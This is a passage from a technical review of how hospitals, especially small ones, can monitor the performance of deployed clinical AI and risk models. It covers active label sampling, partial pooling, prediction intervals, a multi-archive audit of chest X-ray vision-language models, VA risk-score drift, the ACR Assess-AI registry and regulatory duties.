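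A hybrid gives half the budget to each rule. It was nearly as fast as the input-triggered rule after harmful input shifts, but took about twice as long as the rule based on past labels under pure concept shift. The hybrid seems the safer choice for most sites because they cannot know which kind of failure to expect. It would still be slow at a small site. The income experiments compared inputs in blocks of 342 to 401 cases, and a site with 1,000 cases a year would fill only two or three such blocks in that time.

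### Choosing which cases to label

A site can also choose which cases to label, and it makes sense to favour those where the proxy label is most likely to be wrong. Suppose a labelling model has low confidence in its labels for 200 of 1,000 answers, and a person can check 100. The person checks 50 random answers from the low-confidence group (25%) and 50 random answers from the rest (6.25%).

Simply averaging these checks would give a misleading error rate. If the deployed model is wrong on half of the 200 answers and on 10% of the other 800, its error rate is 18%. The person will find about 25 errors in the first group and 5 in the second, an apparent error rate of 30%. The site can correct this by dividing each error by the probability that its answer was checked, as in the adjustment for missing blood cultures. Each error in the first group then counts four times and each error in the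 second 16 times, which gives 100 + 80 = 180 errors in 1,000 answers. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) uses weights of this kind to remove the bias, but finds that they can be useless or harmful for training a neural network on the same labels.

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine the weights with proxy labels:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\tilde{\ell}_i + \left(\ell_i - \tilde{\ell}_i\right)\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\right)$$

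where $m$ is the number of all cases, $\pi_i$ is the probability that a person checks case $i$, and $\xi_i$ is 1 if the person does and 0 otherwise. If all cases have the same probability, this is the prediction-powered estimate with a weight of 1. The best $\pi_i$ is proportional to the typical size of the proxy's error on such a case. For right-or-wrong verdicts, that is the square root of the proxy's error rate. If the labelling model is wrong about 40% of the unsure answers and 2.5% of the others, the person should check the first group four times as often, as in the example. The correction then has 40% less variance than with 100 checks at random.

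In a survey about the 2020 US presidential election, active selection needed over 85% fewer labels than an ordinary random sample to estimate approval of Joe Biden's messaging. Random selection with the same predictions needed only about a third more labels than active selection, so most of the reduction came from the predictions. On a census question about age and income, active selection needed over 60% fewer labels than random selection. But when Zrnic and Candès trained the predictor on only ten labels, active selection did worse than random selection unless they retrained the predictor after every 100 new labels.

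The main danger is a mistake the proxy makes with high confidence, because such cases are rarely checked. If a case had a 0.5% chance of being checked and the person finds that the proxy was wrong, that one error counts as 200 and moves an estimate based on 1,000 cases by 20 percentage points. Zrnic and Candès therefore reserve part of the budget for random checks. If half of the 100 checks are random, every case has at least a 5% chance of being checked, and no error counts more than 20 times.

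Large weights are an even bigger problem for an anytime-valid test, which has to keep its bets small enough to survive the worst single result. In Cao's income experiments, one rule gave each case a fixed probability of being labelled, based on how likely the model seemed to be wrong, with a minimum of 1 in 2,000. This rule raised no alarms in 1,500 runs on three states where the model had become worse. Random labelling at the same 0.5% rate raised an alarm in 854 of those runs. The error predictor came from California and underestimated the errors elsewhere, and the low minimum forced the test to make tiny bets. A site that selects cases for a sequential monitor should keep every probability well above zero, even if that makes the selection less efficient.

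An operator that uses a model for many related tasks must also divide its label budget among them. *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (2026) describes how to combine actively chosen labels with information from related tasks, but leaves open how to choose which cases to label and split the budget at the same time.

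## Borrowing evidence across three radiology archives

A site that cannot label more of its own cases may be able to use labels from other sites that run the same model. The methods for this come from comparisons of hospitals. Tu and Gilthorpe (2007), in *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?*, re-analysed the death rates of 152 English hospital trusts after a newspaper named the highest and the lowest. They found that rates varied more among small trusts than among large ones, as would be expected from chance. A ranking by raw rates therefore tends to put small hospitals at both ends.

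Prediction models, too, are often validated on too little data. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (Debray, Collins and colleagues, 2023) cites a review in which 79% of published validations of COVID-19 models had fewer than 100 events. The experience with the Epic sepsis model showed that results from elsewhere cannot simply replace a hospital's own.

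Partial pooling estimates the model's performance at each site from that site's own data and the other sites' data, weighted by how informative each is. For example, *Quantifying Geographic Variation in Health Care Outcomes in the United States* used a form of partial pooling to reduce the noise in results from low-volume US hospitals.

### Kidney units with no transplants

Woldeyohannes, Cass and colleagues (2026), in *Centers performance for end-stage kidney replacement therapy*, compared how often patients at 17 Australian centres received a kidney transplant within two years of starting treatment for kidney failure. They treated each centre's Indigenous and non-Indigenous patients as separate units, 34 in total. The 17 Indigenous units had only 76 such transplants between them from 2006 to 2023.

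Their model gives each patient a probability of a transplant:

$$\text{log-odds} = \alpha + x^\top\beta + u_j, \qquad u_j \sim N(0, \sigma_u^2)$$

where $x$ describes the patient (age, diabetes and so on) and $u_j$ is the difference between unit $j$ and an average unit. The bell-shaped distribution does the pooling, because it makes a large $u_j$ improbable unless the unit has enough patients to outweigh it. The table shows four of the Indigenous units. The second column divides the actual number of transplants by the number expected for such patients.

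| Unit | Actual / expected transplants | Odds ratio after pooling | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BI | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.23 to 0.85 |
| GI | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.21 to 1.65 |
| FI | 0 | 0.73 | 0.21 to 1.72 |
| II | 0 | 0.68 | 0.27 to 1.63 |

BI and GI had the same raw result, but pooling moved GI much closer to the average of 1, presumably because GI had fewer patients. FI and II had no transplants, yet their pooled estimates are unremarkable. This is partly reasonable. The published ratios imply that an average centre would have had about 1.5 transplants with FI's patients and 1.8 with II's, so chance alone would produce zero transplants about 23% of the time for FI and 17% for II.

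But the model would give much the same estimates if these patients had no real access to transplants. FI, which had no transplants, even ends up looking better than BI, which had some. Only the wide intervals show how little anyone knows about FI. (The figures for FI and GI are approximate, because the simulations behind them had not fully converged.)

### Shrinking a rate towards the average

A simpler version of partial pooling works for a single rate, such as the share of cases that a model gets right. Let $p$ be the true rate at one site. The analyst first describes how $p$ varies among sites with a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$. If the model then gets $y$ of $n$ cases right at this site, the probability of that result is proportional to $p^y(1-p)^{n-y}$. By Bayes' rule, the updated density is proportional to the product of the two:

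$$p^{\alpha+y-1}(1-p)^{\beta+n-y-1}$$

This is another beta distribution, so the prior has the same effect as $\alpha$ extra right answers and $\beta$ extra wrong ones. The estimate is its mean,

$$\hat{p} = \frac{y+\alpha}{n+\alpha+\beta} = \frac{n}{n+\kappa}\cdot\frac{y}{n} + \frac{\kappa}{n+\kappa}\cdot\mu$$

where $\mu = \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ is the average rate among sites and $\kappa = \alpha+\beta$ is the number of cases that the prior is worth.

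Suppose the average is 90% and the prior counts as 20 cases, so $\alpha = 18$ and $\beta = 2$. If the model gets 6 of 10 cases right at a site, the estimate for that site is $(6+18)/(10+20)$, or 80%. This gives the site's own 60% a weight of one third and the average a weight of two thirds.

In empirical Bayes methods, the analyst estimates $\mu$ and $\kappa$ from the data of all the sites. If the true rates have a variance of $\tau^2$ between sites, then $\kappa = \mu(1-\mu)/\tau^2 - 1$. The more alike the sites are, the more cases the prior counts as. For example, a prior that has a mean of 90% and counts as 20 cases implies a standard deviation between sites of about 6.5 percentage points.

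Pooling can make a bad small site look ordinary. Getting only 6 of 10 cases right is fairly strong evidence of a problem, since a model with a true rate of 90% at the site would get 6 or fewer right only 1.3% of the time. Yet the pooled estimate is still 80%, with a 95% interval of 64% to 92%. If the true rate is 60%, the site needs 100 cases before its pooled estimate falls to 65% on average. A site that pools should therefore also test its own results separately, because that test can detect a problem that the pooled estimate hides.

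### When pooling helps

Pooling reduces the effect of chance but pulls an unusual site towards the wrong value. Fairall and Glinnan (2026), in *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, give the expected squared error when a site's own rate has weight $\eta$ and a fixed average $\mu$ has weight $1-\eta$:

$$\text{MSE} = \eta^2 v + (1-\eta)^2(\mu - p)^2$$

Here $v$ is the sampling variance of the site's own rate, which for $n$ cases is $p(1-p)/n$. Setting $\eta = 1$ uses only the site's own rate and gives an error of $v$, while $\eta = 0$ uses only the average and gives an error of $(\mu-p)^2$. Full pooling is therefore better than no pooling exactly when the site's squared distance from the average is smaller than its sampling variance.

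The table shows the typical error (the square root of the MSE), in percentage points, for a site with 10 cases and an average of 90%.

| True rate at the site | Own 10 cases only | One third own, two thirds average | Average only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.5 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 80% | 12.6 | 7.9 | 10 |
| 70% | 14.5 | 14.2 | 20 |
| 60% | 15.5 | 20.7 | 30 |

Partial pooling improves the estimates in the first three rows, though barely in the third, and worsens the estimate in the last. So it helps most sites but gives less accurate estimates for the few that most need attention. Once a site with a true rate of 80% has more than 16 cases, its own data gives a more accurate estimate than the average alone.

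A site cannot check the condition without knowing its true rate, so it can only choose a weight that works well across many sites. The best such weight is $\tau^2/(\tau^2+v)$, where $v$ is now a typical sampling variance. Lee (2026), in *The Geometry of Informativeness*, interprets this fraction as the reliability of a site's own estimate. In the example it is one third, so only a third of the variation in observed rates among sites with 10 cases reflects real differences.

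How much to pool is partly a matter of judgement, so Fairall and Glinnan recommend reporting results for a range of pooling strengths. For the site where the model got 6 of 10 cases right, a prior worth 5 cases gives an estimate of 70%, and one worth 80 cases gives 87%. A hospital that requires at least 75% would reject the model under the first prior and accept it under the second. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) raises the same question for AI evaluations that combine machine-made labels with pooling across subgroups, and proposes choosing between such estimates by cross-validation.

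### The range to expect at a new site

A hospital that has no results of its own yet can still ask how well the model might work there. The average over other hospitals is not enough to answer this, even if it is very precise, because the new hospital may differ from the average. Riley, Ahmed and colleagues (2015), in *Summarising and validating test accuracy results across multiple studies*, recommend a prediction interval, which for $k$ earlier sites is

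$$\hat{\mu} \pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\hat{\tau}^2 + \text{SE}(\hat{\mu})^2}$$

where $\text{SE}(\hat{\mu})$ is the standard error of the average and $t_{k-2}$ comes from a t-distribution with $k-2$ degrees of freedom. For rates, the analyst does the calculation in log-odds and converts the result back.

For example, 11 studies tested an ear thermometer on 2,323 children. The average sensitivity for fever was 65% (95% confidence interval 51% to 77%), but the prediction interval for a new population was 21% to 94%. All the studies used the same brand, threshold and kind of reference thermometer, so identical equipment does not guarantee similar results.

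The interval is much wider when there are few sites. Suppose a model is 85%, 90% and 95% accurate at three hospitals, measured on large samples. The first row below gives the prediction interval for its accuracy at a fourth. The other rows keep the same mean and spread but assume more hospitals.

| Hospitals | $t_{k-2}$ | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.7 | under 1% to over 99% |
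| 5 | 3.2 | 54% to 99% |
| 11 | 2.3 | 70% to 98% |
| 50 | 2.0 | 74% to 97% |

The multiplier is so large for three hospitals because $\tau$ is very hard to estimate from three values. If their accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, the true standard deviation among all hospitals could be anywhere from 2.6 to about 30 points (a 95% interval that assumes a bell-shaped distribution). More patients at the same three hospitals would not narrow this range much. With Beta-Binomial shrinkage around 90%, the prior could therefore be worth more than 130 cases or almost none.

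Simulations in *Random effects meta‐analysis* suggest that the usual confidence interval for the average is too narrow when sites differ a lot and there are fewer than about ten studies. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* that a prediction interval's 95% coverage is an average over repeated sampling, so an interval from one particular set of hospitals may cover more or less than 95% of new hospitals.

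### Three models and three archives

*Auditing Medical Vision–Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) tested how well a hospital can estimate a model's reliability from a few labels of its own and many from elsewhere. Vision-language models take an image and a text prompt and answer in text. Users often get only a verdict, such as "no fluid around the lungs", without a probability, so a hospital cannot use the model's confidence to estimate its accuracy.

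The three models were MedGemma 4B (a general medical model), CheXagent 8B (specialized for chest X-rays), and LLaVA-Med 7B. The researchers asked each model about six findings: collapsed lung tissue, an enlarged heart, consolidation, fluid in the lungs, fluid around the lungs, and air around the lungs. The X-rays came from three archives with very different patients.

| Archive | Source | Studies used | Frequency of the six findings |
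|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | US academic hospital, intensive care | 3,066 | 19% to 97% |
| OpenI | US research hospital, outpatients | 3,851 | 0.4% to 9.7% |
| PadChest | Spanish regional hospital | 4,998 | 0.1% to 9.3% |

The frequencies count only findings that the archive's labels marked as definitely present or absent. At MIMIC-CXR this excluded most of the models' answers.

For each finding, the researchers estimated how often a model's verdict of "present" agrees with the archive's label, and how often a verdict of "absent" does. This gives up to 12 rates, or cells, per model and archive. A verdict can agree with the label and still be wrong, because software extracted the labels from written reports. When one researcher checked 150 studies, her readings agreed only moderately with the labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

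When asked to describe each X-ray, LLaVA-Med reported findings as absent in all 60,070 judgements, but it answered yes to every yes-or-no question. The researchers therefore left it out of the comparison of estimators.

### 97% elsewhere, 60% locally

Each archive in turn served as the receiving hospital. The estimators could use all the data from the other two archives, plus 25, 50, 100 or 200 labelled verdicts from the receiving hospital. The researchers tested the estimators on that hospital's remaining verdicts. Two models, three archives and four label budgets made 24 settings, and the researchers repeated each one ten times.

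The most striking failure came from relying on the other archives alone. MedGemma agreed with 97.0% of the labels at OpenI and PadChest together, but with 60.2% at MIMIC-CXR. Much of this gap probably comes from differences in how common the findings are at each archive. MedGemma rarely reports a finding, which is usually right for outpatients but often wrong in intensive care.

Simply adding local labels to the pool does not fix this. The other two archives supply about 41,400 MedGemma verdicts, so 200 from MIMIC-CXR lower the combined rate only from 97.0% to 96.8%. The ten estimators that Yu and colleagues compared differ mainly in how they keep the local labels from being swamped:

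- The simplest is a constant that gives every verdict the combined agreement rate.
- One family borrows structure across institutions. These are mostly regressions in which the effects of finding, verdict and institution share parameters across all three archives. Some versions give local labels more weight or learn from the data how much to pool.
- Another family estimates each cell from the local labels. It includes a logistic regression on those labels alone and Beta-Binomial shrinkage, which updates each cell's local counts with a prior based mostly on the other archives.

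The table gives results for six of the ten, averaged over the 24 settings. Calibration error is the average gap between estimated and actual agreement, in percentage points. For the Brier score, the outcome is 1 if a verdict agrees with the label and 0 otherwise.

| Estimator | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10.9 | 0.118 |
| Shared regression | 11.4 | 0.116 |
| Shared regression that learns how much to pool | 9.2 | 0.109 |
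| Shared regression, local labels weighted up | 5.9 | 0.087 |
| Regression on local labels only | 5.8 | 0.086 |
| Beta-Binomial | 5.4 | 0.085 |

Borrowing more evidence did not give better results on average. With 200 labels for MedGemma at MIMIC-CXR, calibration error was 37 points for the constant, 21 for the shared regression and 8 for Beta-Binomial shrinkage. The shared regression could even increase the error. For CheXagent at MIMIC-CXR, where the gap to the other two archives was only about 11 points, the shared regression's error was about twice the constant's.

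### What three institutions can settle

The Brier score was 0.0853 for Beta-Binomial shrinkage and 0.0855 for regression on local labels only. Each method did better in about half of the settings, and using a different software version changed the regression's results by more than the difference between the two methods. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend neither as a default. The comparison also suggests that the prior from other hospitals added little, since regression on local labels alone worked about as well.

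Choosing an estimator by testing several on other hospitals gave much worse results than always using either of the two best estimators. The researchers tried this with seven of the ten estimators, using no labels from the receiving hospital to make the choice. The chosen estimators had an average Brier score of 0.1083. Each choice was based on two trial runs, and each run borrowed from one archive instead of the two available at the real site. The estimator that did best in those runs was often not the best at the receiving hospital.

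The advantage of Beta-Binomial shrinkage over the shared regression is also less certain than it looks. Shrinkage improved the Brier score by 0.0841 at MIMIC-CXR and 0.0080 at OpenI, but worsened it by 0.0005 at PadChest. The average improvement is 0.0305, and resampling the institutions gives a 95% interval of −0.0005 to 0.0841. With only three institutions, the ends of that interval are the lowest and highest of the three values. Yu and colleagues call the result exploratory for this reason, and the study's 345,000 verdicts do not make up for having so few institutions.

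### Intervals that are too narrow

The researchers also tested the Beta-Binomial method's 95% intervals for how many of the remaining verdicts in each cell would agree with the labels. The intervals contained the actual number in only 87.0% of 1,876 checks, although they were about 30 percentage points wide on average. Coverage was 96.6% at PadChest but lowest, at 78.2%, at MIMIC-CXR, the hospital that differed most from the others. It was also lower for verdicts of "present" (82.0%) than for "absent" (88.8%).

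One likely reason is that the method treats the estimated prior as if it were known exactly. Simulations in *Study specific prediction intervals for random‐effects meta‐analysis* (van Aert, Schmid and colleagues, 2021) showed a similar problem. Intervals around shrunken estimates covered the true values far too rarely when the real differences between studies were small but not negligible.

Even an accurate estimate of agreement can hide a model's failure to detect findings. MedGemma never reported a finding as present in its 21,862 judgements at PadChest, so its sensitivity was zero. It still agreed with more than 90% of the labels for every finding, because each finding affected fewer than 10% of patients there. A hospital where findings are rare should therefore also label X-rays on which a radiologist reported each finding, because a random sample of 200 verdicts would include very few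 of them.

Agreement with the labels fell by 3.0 points for MedGemma and 11.4 for CheXagent when the researchers asked yes-or-no questions about the same images instead of requesting a description. Yu and colleagues advise hospitals to estimate agreement again for each site and each way of using the model. The yes-or-no format has an advantage if the hospital can see the probabilities behind the answers, because these distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.80 for MedGemma and 0.74 for CheXagent. A cell-level estimate can't do this within a cell, because it gives every verdict there the same value.

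### Conformal sets for a new hospital

Conformal prediction does not assume a beta or bell-shaped distribution. However, ordinary conformal methods treat all cases as exchangeable, and patients from the same hospital resemble each other more than patients from different hospitals do. In *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) developed a version for grouped data, which assumes that hospitals are exchangeable with each other and that patients are exchangeable within each hospital.

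With $K$ calibration hospitals, the method gives each one a total weight of $1/(K+1)$, divided equally among its patients' nonconformity scores. The remaining $1/(K+1)$ goes to the new hospital, whose unknown scores the method treats as infinitely large. A 90% prediction set can exclude an answer only if this remaining share is at most 10%, so the method needs at least nine calibration hospitals, however many patients each has. With three archives the share is 25%, so every 90% set would include all possible answers.

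This method is for a hospital's first patient and cannot use local cases. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) extends it to a hospital that has a few. The new hospital's data are incomplete while the others' are complete, so the hospitals are no longer exchangeable. To handle this, the extended method randomly picks another hospital with more cases than the new one has so far, and assumes that the new hospital will eventually have as many. It then removes the chosen hospital from the calibration data. Half of the local cases help adapt the predictions to the new hospital, and the other half join the calibration scores.

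Having twenty local cases may not reduce the number of other hospitals needed. If every other hospital has 200 cases, the method treats 180 of the new hospital's 190 calibration scores as infinitely large, and a useful 90% set requires ten other hospitals. If the others have only 25 cases each, four are enough, because the new hospital's data are then nearly complete.

The guarantee also assumes that a hospital's size is unrelated to its patients or outcomes. This may be the hardest assumption to accept for a small rural hospital, whose patients and equipment may differ from those of a large academic centre. Beta-Binomial shrinkage makes a similar assumption when it uses one prior for hospitals of all sizes.

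### Errors that cancel between hospitals

A conformal guarantee for a group of hospitals is an average, so good overall coverage does not mean good coverage at each one. In September 2026, You, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, constructed an example with two equally large hospitals. Half of the patients at each have a certain measurement on record. The prediction sets contain the true outcome for these shares of patients:

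| | Measurement recorded | Not recorded | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Hospital B | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Both | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Every total is exactly 90%, so checking each hospital and, separately, each patient group would reveal no problem. Yet one group at each hospital has twice the permitted error rate. The excess errors are not due to chance, so more data would not remove them.

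The researchers found a milder version in real records from 106,488 intensive-care patients at 82 US hospitals. They predicted deaths and calibrated the prediction sets separately for patients with and without a chosen measurement. With logistic regression, this reduced the worst group's coverage error by 1.9 points when they pooled patients across the test hospitals, but by only about 0.5 points when they measured the error within each hospital and then averaged. The difference arose mostly because errors in opposite directions had cancelled out in the pooled figure. With a decision-tree model, the error fell by 0.3 points when pooled and rose by 0.2 when averaged across hospitals, though neither change is clearly different from zero.

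The same averaging can hide errors in the outcome that matters most. With the decision-tree model, the sets contained the true outcome for 89.5% of all patients but only 16.1% of those who died. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so sets that mostly predict survival can come close to 90% coverage. Calibrating by both predicted risk and outcome raised coverage among patients who died to 90.8%, but 63.7% of all patients then got a set containing both survival and death, which gives staff no guidance.

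You and colleagues recommend that studies of several hospitals report which groups they checked and how they weighted and combined the hospitals. A small hospital will still struggle to check its own coverage. In the two-hospital example, the researchers compared two calibration methods using 25 test patients for each combination of hospital and group. They got the wrong method or a tie 64% of the time, and needed 1,000 patients per combination to reduce this to 2%.

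## A national health system and the rules on monitoring

The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) runs one risk model on more than five million primary-care patients and can check their later outcomes, which gives it more evidence than any single hospital could collect. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, used these records to test whether the model's performance changed from 2016 to 2021.

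The model, version 2.5 of the Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score, predicts whether a veteran will be hospitalized or die within 90 days. It is a logistic regression trained on 2016 data, and the VA deployed it in January 2019. The researchers recalculated a December score for every patient in each year, 27.8 million scores for 7.2 million veterans in all, and compared the scores with outcomes measured the following March. The VA converts the predicted risks to percentiles, and several of its offices treat the top 10% of patients as high-risk. The figures in the table are calculated from the published shares of correct and incorrect classifications at that threshold.

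| Year of score | Hospitalized or died | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 18% | 48% |
| 2017 | 3.9% | 19% | 48% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 18% | 47% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 16% | 50% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 14% | 48% |

Precision fell by 4.0 percentage points from 2016 to 2020 (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.1). The false positive rate rose from 8.5% to 8.8%, which Kolla and colleagues equate to 18,288 more false positives. Accuracy was 89.9% in both years, so a monitor that tracked only accuracy would have shown no change.

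It is less clear whether the model got worse. It always flags about a tenth of patients, so its precision is its sensitivity times the outcome rate, divided by 10%. Sensitivity was almost the same in 2020 as in 2016. Had it not changed, the lower outcome rate alone would have reduced precision to 14.4%, so nearly all of the drop in precision came from veterans being hospitalized or dying less often. The AUROC was also stable, although the predicted risks were no longer well calibrated for the patients at highest risk. The lower precision still matters to staff, who now have to review seven flagged patients to find one true case, up from five and a half.

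Kolla and colleagues link the drift to COVID-19. But most of the drop in precision came between the 2018 and 2019 scores, and neither of the shorter periods they compared (2016 to 2018 and 2019 to 2020) covers that change. The outcomes for the 2019 scores run only to March 2020, so the pandemic can explain only part of that change. The researchers mention better data quality and new diagnostic criteria as other reasons an outcome rate can change.

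They also found that 19 of the model's inputs had shifted, including office visits, telephone consultations, hospital stays, blood pressure and two blood tests. Diagnoses and prescriptions hardly changed. When the researchers retrained the model without the shifted inputs, the drift was just as large, so an alarm about these inputs would have been correct, but fixing them would not have helped.

### What one clinic could have seen

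A clinic with 1,000 enrolled veterans who resemble the national average would have about 100 high-risk patients each December. In 2016, 18 of them would go on to be hospitalized or die, compared with 14 in 2020. The exact 95% intervals for the clinic's precision would be 11% to 27% in 2016 and 8% to 22% in 2020, so they largely overlap.

The next table gives the chance that a clinic would detect the drop by comparing the two years, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

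| Enrolled veterans | High-risk patients each year | Chance of detecting the drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 19% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 53% |
| 10,500 | 1,050 | 80% |

The VA updates the score weekly, so the smallest clinic could check four separate 90-day periods a year. That would raise its chance to 46% at best, and probably less, because many of the same patients would appear in each period.

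There would be too few hospitalizations and deaths to monitor sensitivity. In the 90-day period for 2016, about 38 of the 1,000 veterans would be hospitalized or die, and the model would flag 18 of them. In the 90-day period for 2020, about 30 would be hospitalized or die, and the model would flag 14.

The clinic would do better to monitor the model's inputs, because every patient provides data, not just those flagged. If an input's average moves by a tenth of a standard deviation, the researchers' threshold for a large shift, a single test on 1,000 patients a year detects it about 60% of the time. But staff would have noticed some shifts without a test, such as the move to telephone visits in 2020.

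Drift can also distort measures built on the score. One VA quality measure, the share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit, stayed between 2.6% and 2.9% from 2018 to 2020. But among those who received a visit, the share who were not hospitalized and did not die within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%. Some of them may still have benefited from the visit. The clinic in the example would have about three such patients a year.

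### A registry for radiology AI

Most hospitals do not belong to a system like the VA, and small ones rarely appear in the research. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) found that most reports of deployed models came from large academic hospitals and that few described any ongoing monitoring.

A registry is one way to gather the evidence that these hospitals lack. The American College of Radiology (ACR) launched one called Assess-AI in November 2024. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, a participating site sends the AI tool's results, the radiologist's report, the patient's demographics, and technical details of the scan. The site removes identifying details except the scan date. A language model then checks each report for a finding such as bleeding in the skull. The registry compares the language model's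 answer with the AI tool's result and calculates the concordance rate, the share of scans on which the two agree.

The site gets back a monthly dashboard for each tool, showing its own concordance rate beside the national one. It can also compare itself with facilities of a similar type, region and setting (urban or rural). Enrolment is cheap compared with hiring an analyst. It costs 500 dollars for an organisation new to ACR's registries, plus a fee that starts at 1,500 dollars for up to five locations and five radiologists.

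Comparing a small site's rate with the national rate could mislead the site. *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (Stjepanovic, 2025) describes a chart with a 95% confidence interval around the national rate and a green star for the site. The guide mentions no interval for the star. Suppose the national rate is 95%, known to within a fraction of a point, and the site scans 40 heads a month. Even if the site's true rate is also 95%, the star will land outside the national interval in 72% of months, because only a result of exactly 38 out of 40 falls inside it. If 36 of the 40 scans agree, the site's rate is 90%, but its 95% interval runs from 76% to 97%, which includes the national rate. An interval around the star would fix much of this problem, and the registry holds the data needed for partial pooling.

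A small site probably gains more from results at other sites. If an update makes a tool worse everywhere, the national rate can show it within a month or two, when the tool has processed only a few dozen scans at the small site. The registry also records scanners and software versions. *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) gives the example of a scanner upgrade that lowers concordance for one model. A site with a single scanner could learn about such a problem from sites that upgraded first, if the registry shared the finding. A fault that affects only the small site would still be hard to find.

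The dashboard also shows how common each finding is locally, which matters because many tools gained approval based on data in which the disease was more common. If a tool has 90% sensitivity and wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients, two-thirds of its alerts are right when 10% of patients have the disease. When only 2% have it, about a quarter are right, even though the tool is working as designed. Coombs and colleagues suggest that a site where the disease is less common lower its expectations or consider another product.

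It is hard to judge how much the registry has found so far. ACR's announcement about its imaging AI work (2026) lists twelve uses that the registry supports, including spinal fractures and blood clots in the lung, but gives no results or number of participants. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reports that 22 health systems with 965 facilities had joined ARCH-AI, but this is a separate programme that recognises sites for good AI governance.

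### Agreement is not correctness

A radiologist's report can be wrong, and a language model can misread it. ACR calls the extracted findings "surrogate ground truth" because of the second problem. If the language model misread 2% of reports at random, a tool that always agreed with the radiologists would appear to disagree with them 2% of the time. High agreement can also be nearly meaningless for rare findings. MedGemma had high agreement on the Spanish X-rays even though it never reported a finding.

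A more serious problem arises when radiologists see the AI tool's result before they write their report. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a bleed, and the tool misses ten of them but makes no other errors. Careful radiologists find nine of those ten bleeds, so concordance is 99.1%. If they come to rely on the tool and find only five, concordance rises to 99.5% even though four more patients go home with an undetected bleed.

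In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) watched for this kind of change at two large British hospital trusts. Over ten sessions in three months, four readers at each trust looked at 180 chest X-rays with the output of one of two commercial AI tools, and accepted or rejected the output. Agreement stayed flat at one trust, but at the other it rose from about 70% to 83%, according to the fitted model. The tools had not improved, because they had not been updated. The readers may have learned when to trust them or stopped looking as carefully, and the researchers say their design cannot distinguish the two.

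This was a simulation on old X-rays with only eight readers, and several of the researchers work for the company that makes the monitoring platform. No single reader's control chart crossed its limits. But a registry with millions of scans would have the same ambiguity, because more data about agreement does not show who was right.

Assess-AI partly addresses this by letting a reviewer at the site open each case where the report and the AI result disagree and compare both with the scan. The reviewer can then settle which was right. This cannot uncover a bleed that both missed, because nobody reviews the cases where they agree. A site could also have someone who has seen neither result read a small random sample of those scans.

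### What the rules ask of makers

The European Union's AI Act places the main duty to monitor a high-risk system on its maker, which the Act calls the provider. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. For AI in medical devices, this duty starts in August 2027 at the earliest. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028 and dropping a planned binding template for the monitoring plan.

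The EU's medical device regulation requires manufacturers to carry out clinical follow-up after launch. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* notes that the depth of this follow-up depends on the device's purpose and risks. It also reports that surveillance in Europe and the US has in practice focused on malfunctions, serious injuries and deaths, with little systematic assessment of whether radiology AI still performs well.

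That focus suits a device that visibly breaks, such as a pump, better than a prediction model. When a model starts missing more cases, each miss looks like an ordinary diagnostic error, so nobody sees a malfunction to report. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the reports that do reach the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adverse-event database, for AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. Much of the data was missing, and the rest was often inaccurate or vague.

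In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including which signs should trigger a closer look. The request was for discussion and created no new requirements.

An October 2024 review of reporting gaps, cited by Dolin and colleagues, found that 9% of FDA-registered AI tools had a surveillance plan. The review examined what had been reported, so some makers may have plans they did not publish, but a hospital can't rely on a plan it has never seen. Evidence from before and after approval is similarly thin. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* linked only 34 of the devices cleared by December 2025 to a registered prospective trial.

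### What the rules ask of users

Users such as hospitals have lighter duties under the AI Act. A hospital must monitor a high-risk system according to the maker's instructions, report risks to the maker, and suspend use if the system seems dangerous. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. That may be too short for a small site, which could need more than a year to collect enough cases for a test. In the British trial run, the platform deleted raw monitoring data after only 30 days, and the researchers lost two of their three analyses at one trust.

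US hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but most of what they are asked to do about routine performance is voluntary. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group, issued joint guidance in September 2025 that recommends ongoing quality monitoring. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats monitoring as central to its voluntary risk framework. Its 2026 report on the challenges of monitoring deployed AI describes open problems but sets no requirements.

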